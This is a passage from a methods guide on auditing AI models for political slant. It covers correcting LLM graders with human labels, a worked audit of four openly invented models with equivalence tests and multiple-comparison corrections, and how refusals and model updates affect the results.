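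Other discrepancies were larger. Gemini scored GPT-5.5 lower than expected by 5.6 points and Grok 4.3 higher by 4.8. The model trained by Phan and colleagues came first with every grader, but GPT-5.5 beat Grok by almost 13 points when GPT-5.5 was the grader and lost by 3 when Gemini was. Phan and colleagues nonetheless describe the ranking as preserved across graders. An auditor who used only one of these two graders would not have noticed the reversal.

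These percentages are unsigned, so they show how strict each grader is but not which way it leans. The graders also recorded which side each uneven pair favoured, so a table of signed scores would show each grader's lean relative to the others. To detect a lean that all the graders share, the auditor needs labels from outside the group.

### Correcting the grader with human labels

People can label a small random sample of the answers, and the auditor can use their labels to correct the grader's average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the estimator

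$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big)$$

where $f$ is the grader's score, $N$ is the number of answers that only the grader has scored, and $Y_i$ is the human label for each of $n$ further answers that both have scored. The second term is the grader's average error on those answers. If they are a random sample from the same population, the result is unbiased however poor the grader is. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s.

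The standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the grader's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ the variance of its scores. Take the grader from the first example and score left answers as -1, balanced ones as 0 and right ones as +1. The grader scores 10,000 independent answers, and people label 500 more. The table gives the expected results in percentage points.

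| Method | Expected net lean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | -4.8 | 0.7 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 2.8 |
| Grader corrected with human labels | 0 | 1.4 |

Without the grader, people would have to label more than 2,100 answers to reach a standard error of 1.4. The saving is this large because the grader makes few errors, and it can disappear with a less accurate grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested a related correction with seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None of the graders was accurate enough there for the corrected result to improve on the human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

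Each model in the audit needs its own human labels. The first example's grader shifts one unslanted model's score by -4.8 points and the more balanced one's by -7.2. If the auditor pools equal numbers of labels from both, the correction adds 6 points to each score. The models end up at +1.2 and -1.2, so the false gap of 2.4 points remains. Mozer shows that collecting more labels does not reduce this kind of bias.

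If an auditor has labels only for an older model, the method in Lee and colleagues may work better. It uses those labels to estimate how often the grader mislabels each kind of answer, then corrects the grader's results for the newer model. For the more balanced model, the grader labels 14% of answers left, 6.8% right and 79.2% balanced. Since it recognises 88% of balanced answers, the true balanced share is 79.2/0.88 = 90%. Subtracting the balanced answers it mislabelled as left (9% of all answers) and right (1.8%) leaves 5% on each side, which is correct. This assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for both models' answers.

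The sample that people label should also include answers on which all the graders agree, because a sample of only disputed answers would miss every error that the graders share.

### Who should label the answers

People often disagree about political slant too. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025), three human judges who labelled political documents as left, centre or right agreed only 64% of the time. Some of the disagreement is partisan. *EVINCE* (2024) describes a 2016 study by Budak and colleagues in which Republicans often saw news about Republican scandals as negatively biased, while Democrats saw it as neutral. The correction moves a model's score to the labellers' standard, so if most labellers come from one side, it can replace the grader's slant with theirs.

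The auditor should therefore recruit equal numbers of labellers from the left and the right, hide the models' names from them, and have at least one person from each side label every sampled answer. $Y_i$ is then the average of the two sides' labels. Labellers will probably disagree less if they are asked specific questions, such as whether an answer includes any argument for the other side, than if they are asked whether it is biased.

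The auditor should also calculate the correction separately with each side's labels and publish both results. The direction of the slant is settled only if both results have the same sign, as with any other choice of zero.

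## An audit worked through from design to verdict

To reach a usable verdict, an auditor has to deal with topics, wording, graders and the choice of zero in the same audit. This section works through an audit of four invented models, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm. Their figures are also invented, but the calculations would be the same for real models.

### What the auditor decides first

The auditor settles four things before collecting any answers. The question is whether each model leans to one side when Americans ask for help with a policy issue. The prompt population is English requests to explain or write about an issue, from users who reveal nothing about their politics. The auditor draws 60 economic and 60 social topics at random from a list of recent bills and ballot measures and puts each topic into the same six neutral templates, which gives 720 answers per model. The reference point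 is the position at which a panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans sees no lean on average, on a scale from -50 (left) to +50 (right).

The fourth decision is the smallest slant that would matter. In the auditor's pilot, adding one partisan sentence to a balanced answer moved its score by about 5 points, so the auditor sets the margin at 5. Some buyers may want more assurance, so the plan also includes a stricter margin of 3. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) similarly tested whether eight models were equivalent, using a margin of 5 percentage points and checks at 3 and 7. The auditor sets the margins before seeing the audit's scores, because choosing them afterward could let almost any model pass.

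The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends a similar order of work. In January 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary practices that start with defining the objectives, then cover running the evaluation and reporting the results.

### The full model

The auditor treats each score as a sum of seven parts:

$$y_{mkjh} = \mu + \delta_m + \theta_k + \lambda_{mk} + w_j + g_h + \varepsilon_{mkjh}$$

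The table explains each term and what the auditor needs in order to separate it from the others.

| Term | What it absorbs | What separates it |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu$, overall mean | The four models' average, plus any error that affects every score | Human labels, for the graders' shared error |
| $\delta_m$, model slant | Model $m$'s distance from that average | Giving all models the same prompts and graders |
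| $\theta_k$, topic | The pull of topic $k$ on every model | Asking every model about every topic |
| $\lambda_{mk}$, model-by-topic departure | Model $m$'s extra lean on topic $k$ | Several answers from each model on each topic |
| $w_j$, template | The pull of template $j$ on every answer | Using every template on every topic |
| $g_h$, grader | Grader $h$'s lean relative to the other grader | Having both graders score every answer |
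| $\varepsilon$, residual | Differences between runs, and wording effects specific to one topic | Repeated runs, to split these two |

The scores are distances from the reference point, so a model's slant from zero is $\mu + \delta_m$, not $\delta_m$ alone. A crossed design, however large, cannot separate $\mu$ from a lean that both graders share. The auditor therefore has people from both parties label 300 answers from each model and uses the labels to correct the graders' scores.

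The auditor estimates the topic, model-by-topic and template terms with partial pooling, which shrinks the noisiest estimates most. Four models and two graders are too few to show how much models or graders vary in general, so the auditor estimates the model and grader terms without pooling. The auditor also estimates each model's average on economic topics and on social topics without pooling, because the plan names those two groups in advance.

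*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) applies a similar equation to ordinary benchmarks. Six models answered the same 1,497 questions. When the equation had a term for the subject but none for the individual question, the standard error of the gap between two models was 1.57 percentage points. Adding the question term reduced it to 1.30. In one of the paper's simulations, the software estimated zero variation between clusters even though the clusters differed. An auditor with only six templates should be just as wary of an estimate of zero variation between templates.

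The equation also assumes that each template shifts every model's score by the same amount. The auditor can check this by computing each model's average score under each of the six templates, and add another term if the pattern differs between models.

### How small a slant can the audit detect?

Suppose the pilot finds standard deviations of 6 points for topics, 6 for model-by-topic departures, 1.2 for templates and 6 for the residual. The table shows what each source adds to the squared standard error.

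| Source | One model's slant | Gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model-by-topic departures | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Templates | 0.24 | 0 |
| Grader correction | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Residual | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Standard error | 1.0 | 0.96 |

A gap between two models would have a standard error of 1.4 if the auditor gave each model different topics and templates. Giving both models the same ones removes two sources of random error, the choice of topics and the choice of templates.

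A measured slant counts as established only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. It falls short of the true slant by more than 0.84 standard errors only 20% of the time, so a true slant of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors will pass the test 80% of the time. The standard error in this audit is 1 point, so that slant is 2.8 points, well below the margin of 5. To detect smaller slants, the auditor could use four times as many topics, but this would reduce the standard error only to about 0.7 points because the template and grader errors would remain.

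### Alder: no established lean, but not shown to be neutral

Alder's average is -1.8 with a standard error of 1.0. The 95% interval, -3.8 to +0.2, includes zero, so the audit does not establish a lean. If Alder's true slant were exactly -1.8, an audit of this size would detect it only about 44% of the time.

The result also does not show that Alder is neutral. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, since a small enough evaluation will not detect a difference. An auditor could find no significant slant in almost any model by asking about only five topics.

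In *equivalence testing*, the auditor instead starts by assuming that the slant is at least as large as the margin and checks whether the data rule that out. This takes two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one for a slant of -5 or further left and the other for a slant of +5 or further right. Alder's average is 3.2 standard errors from -5 and 6.8 from +5. Both distances exceed the required 1.645, so the auditor can conclude that Alder's slant is within 5 points of zero. With a margin of 3, the average is 1.2 standard errors from -3, so the auditor can't rule out a slant of -3 or further left.

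A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. Alder's interval, about -3.4 to -0.2, lies inside ±5 but not inside ±3. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that this test uses a 90% interval while the ordinary test against zero uses a 95% one. The interval is 90% because each one-sided test leaves out 5% at its own end. Alder's 90% interval excludes zero, but that does not establish a lean, because the plan set the 95% interval as the standard for that.

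The data therefore support "within 5 points of zero" but not "within 3". They don't show that Alder's slant is larger than 3 either.

A model can also have an established lean that is too small to matter. With a standard error of 0.2, an average of -1.8 would be clearly left of zero but within 3 points of it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for a trivial effect to look significant, so it reported the tightest margin its data supported. For Alder, that margin would be about 3.4. A buyer with a different margin in mind can use this figure, but the auditor shouldn't present it as a test that Alder passed, since it comes from Alder's own results. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, call such figures exclusion bounds.

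### Two ways to weaken an equivalence test

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2025), in *Relative Bias*, applied equivalence testing to the difference between one language model and a group of others. They set the margin at 2.81 times the standard deviation of the other models' average scores. If that standard deviation were 1 point, the margin would be 2.8 points, but if it were 4, the margin would be 11.2. A model could therefore pass simply because the other models disagreed with each other. They also started from the assumption that the difference is within the margin, so an audit with too little data would find no bias by default. As they acknowledge, the method does not measure the absolute level of bias.

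A persuasion experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues is a better example. Before having people discuss policy with language models, the researchers registered the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. When the models had no instructions to argue for a side, the researchers detected no shift in people's attitudes, and their interval excluded even that smallest effect.

### These topics, or topics like them?

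Alder's result also depends on whether the auditor wants to describe the 120 topics in the audit or the larger list they came from. For the 120 topics alone, the two topic rows in the variance table drop out, the standard error falls to 0.63, and the 95% interval becomes -3.0 to -0.6, which establishes a left lean. The same answers don't establish that Alder would lean left on other topics like these. The auditor asked about policy issues in general, so the wider interval is the right one for the verdict.

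In the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on all similar questions. They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. Equations of this general kind (*generalized linear mixed models*) estimated accuracy on all similar questions more precisely than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, notes that two language models can differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. It recommends that evaluators state which statistical model they used and what it assumes.

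### Birch: two leans that cancel

The table gives the results for all four models. The averages for each group of topics have a standard error of about 1.3.

| Model | Economic topics | Social topics | All topics | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | -2.5 | -1.1 | -1.8 | -3.8 to +0.2 | -3.4 to -0.2 |
| Birch | -6.3 | +5.9 | -0.2 | -2.2 to +1.8 | -1.8 to +1.4 |
| Cedar | -5.0 | -4.2 | -4.6 | -6.6 to -2.6 | -6.2 to -3.0 |
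| Elm | -0.4 | +1.0 | +0.3 | -1.7 to +2.3 | -1.3 to +1.9 |

Birch's average is the closest to zero and passes even the stricter margin, although Birch leans more strongly than any other model on both groups of topics. Aldahoul and colleagues note that a voter can look moderate by having no opinions, moderate opinions, or strong opinions that offset each other. Birch fits the last description, while Elm is close to zero on both groups.

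The report should therefore lead with Birch's two leans: "Birch leans left by 6.3 points on economic topics and right by 5.9 on social ones. These leans nearly cancel when both groups of topics count equally." Calling Birch neutral would mislead a buyer whose users mostly ask about crime or immigration. If 70% of the questions were about social topics, Birch would lean right by about 2.2 points on average. Before publishing, the auditor should check whether a few badly worded questions caused either lean.

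Cedar is the only model with an established overall lean. Its slant is probably between 2.6 and 6.6 points to the left, so the audit can't determine whether it exceeds the 5-point margin.

### Six comparisons and 480 topic scores

Four models make six pairs, and if the auditor tests each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is well above 5%. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and found a false difference in 19% of trials. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests (the *Bonferroni* correction) reduced that to about 4%. In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six real models, five of the 15 pairs looked different before correction but only three afterwards.

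*Holm's method* is a little less strict. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/6, the second with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Cedar differs from Elm by 4.9 points and from Birch by 4.4, and both p-values are well below their thresholds. The gap of 2.8 between Cedar and Alder has a p-value of 0.0035, below its threshold of 0.0125. The gap of 2.1 between Elm and Alder has a p-value of 0.029, which would be significant on its own but is above its threshold of 0.0167. The audit therefore shows that Cedar is to the left of the other three but does not establish an order among them.

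Four models on 120 topics produce 480 topic scores, and about 24 would look significant by chance if no model had any unusual leans. The auditor's main tests therefore use only the eight group averages. With a Bonferroni correction, an average has to be about 3.6 points from zero to count as significant. Birch and Cedar exceed that threshold on both groups, and the other two models exceed it on neither. The auditor can still search the 480 scores for possible leans, preferably with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, but would need new prompts to confirm any that turn up.

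### Refusals

Elm refused 29 of its 720 requests (4%), so its average of +0.3 covers only the answers it gave. Leaving out the refused requests is harmless only if Elm's answers to them would have averaged about the same, which nobody can observe.

Real refusals are rarely spread evenly. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that two Llama models refused mostly on subjects such as Gaza, abortion and Ukraine, and seldom on climate or healthcare, so dropping those refusals changes the mix of topics in the remaining answers. In the Swiss referendum test in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Gemini refused 98% of short questions in German but only 13% of those that came with full background.

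A model's total refusal rate also may not show which side it refuses. *Poli-Bias* tested models on matched prompts about international conflicts. GPT-OSS-120B fully refused 21.1% of requests, but refused only one side in 3.8% of pairs. Qwen3.5-397B refused about half as often overall (10.6%), but refused only one side in 12.2% of pairs.

Scoring a refusal as zero doesn't solve the problem. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, studied answers to questions about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Most of the scoring tools that could distinguish between answers treated refusals as unbiased, so including refusals made the model's treatment of North Koreans look better. Refusals can also be miscounted. In a second dataset, a filter that recognised only straight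 apostrophes missed 20 refusals containing "can't" with a curly one, which lowered the measured ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.76 to 1.15.

The auditor can bound the effect of refusals by filling in extreme values for the missing answers. If all 29 of Elm's missing answers had scored -50, its average would be -1.7, and if all had scored +50, it would be +2.3. With sampling error included, the range is about -3.4 to +3.9. Elm is therefore within 5 points of zero whatever the missing answers would have been, but showing that it is within 3 requires an assumption about them. It is enough to assume that none would have scored beyond 20 in either direction, which narrows the range to -2.2 to +2.7.

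These bounds are informative only when refusals are rare. Timoneda calculated similar bounds for how far answers on abortion move with each step in the user's ideology. GPT-5.5 refused 7% of the time, and its estimate of 0.79 points had worst-case bounds of 0.32 and 1.08. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 92% of the time, and its bounds of -2.55 and +2.59 don't establish even the direction of the movement, so the main finding for a model like that is its pattern of refusals.

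### Testing again after an update

Suppose Alder's developer releases a new version. If the auditor tests it with new topics and templates, the standard error of the change is 1.4 points, and the auditor can reliably detect only a shift of about 4 points or more. Reusing the old prompts removes the shared topic and template effects from the comparison. If the two versions' topic departures also have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to about 0.66 points, and the auditor can reliably detect a shift of 1.9 points. The auditor should keep some prompts unpublished, in case the developer trains the new version on the public ones.

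The grader may have changed too. Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three model graders score the same research proposals. The new Qwen grader was more lenient than the old one by about 0.3 standard deviations. In the invented audit, scores for single answers have a standard deviation of about 10.5 points, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations would move every score by about 3 points, which is more than Alder's slant. The new Mistral grader gave 93% of the proposals the same score, a problem that recalibration can't fix.

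The auditor should therefore save the old answers and have the new grader score them alongside the new ones. Saving them is essential because developers withdraw old models. Timoneda could compare Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 only by using saved conversations, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

### What the report must state

- The question, the prompt population, how the auditor chose the topics, and whether the result covers only those topics or others like them.
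- The reference point and the smallest slant that would matter, with the date on which the auditor fixed them.
- The exact model versions, settings and test dates.
- The statistical model, its assumptions and the size of each variance component.
- Each model's signed slant with its standard error and 95% interval, the result of the equivalence test, and the smallest slant the audit could detect with 80% power.
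- Results for each group of topics, especially when the average is near zero.
- The number of comparisons the auditor made, including those that found nothing, and the correction used.
- Refusal rates by model and topic group (and by side, if the prompts take sides), how the auditor scored refusals, and how far they could move the result.
- The grader versions, the human labels and the size of the correction.
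- Where other researchers can get the answers, and enough of the prompts to repeat the test.
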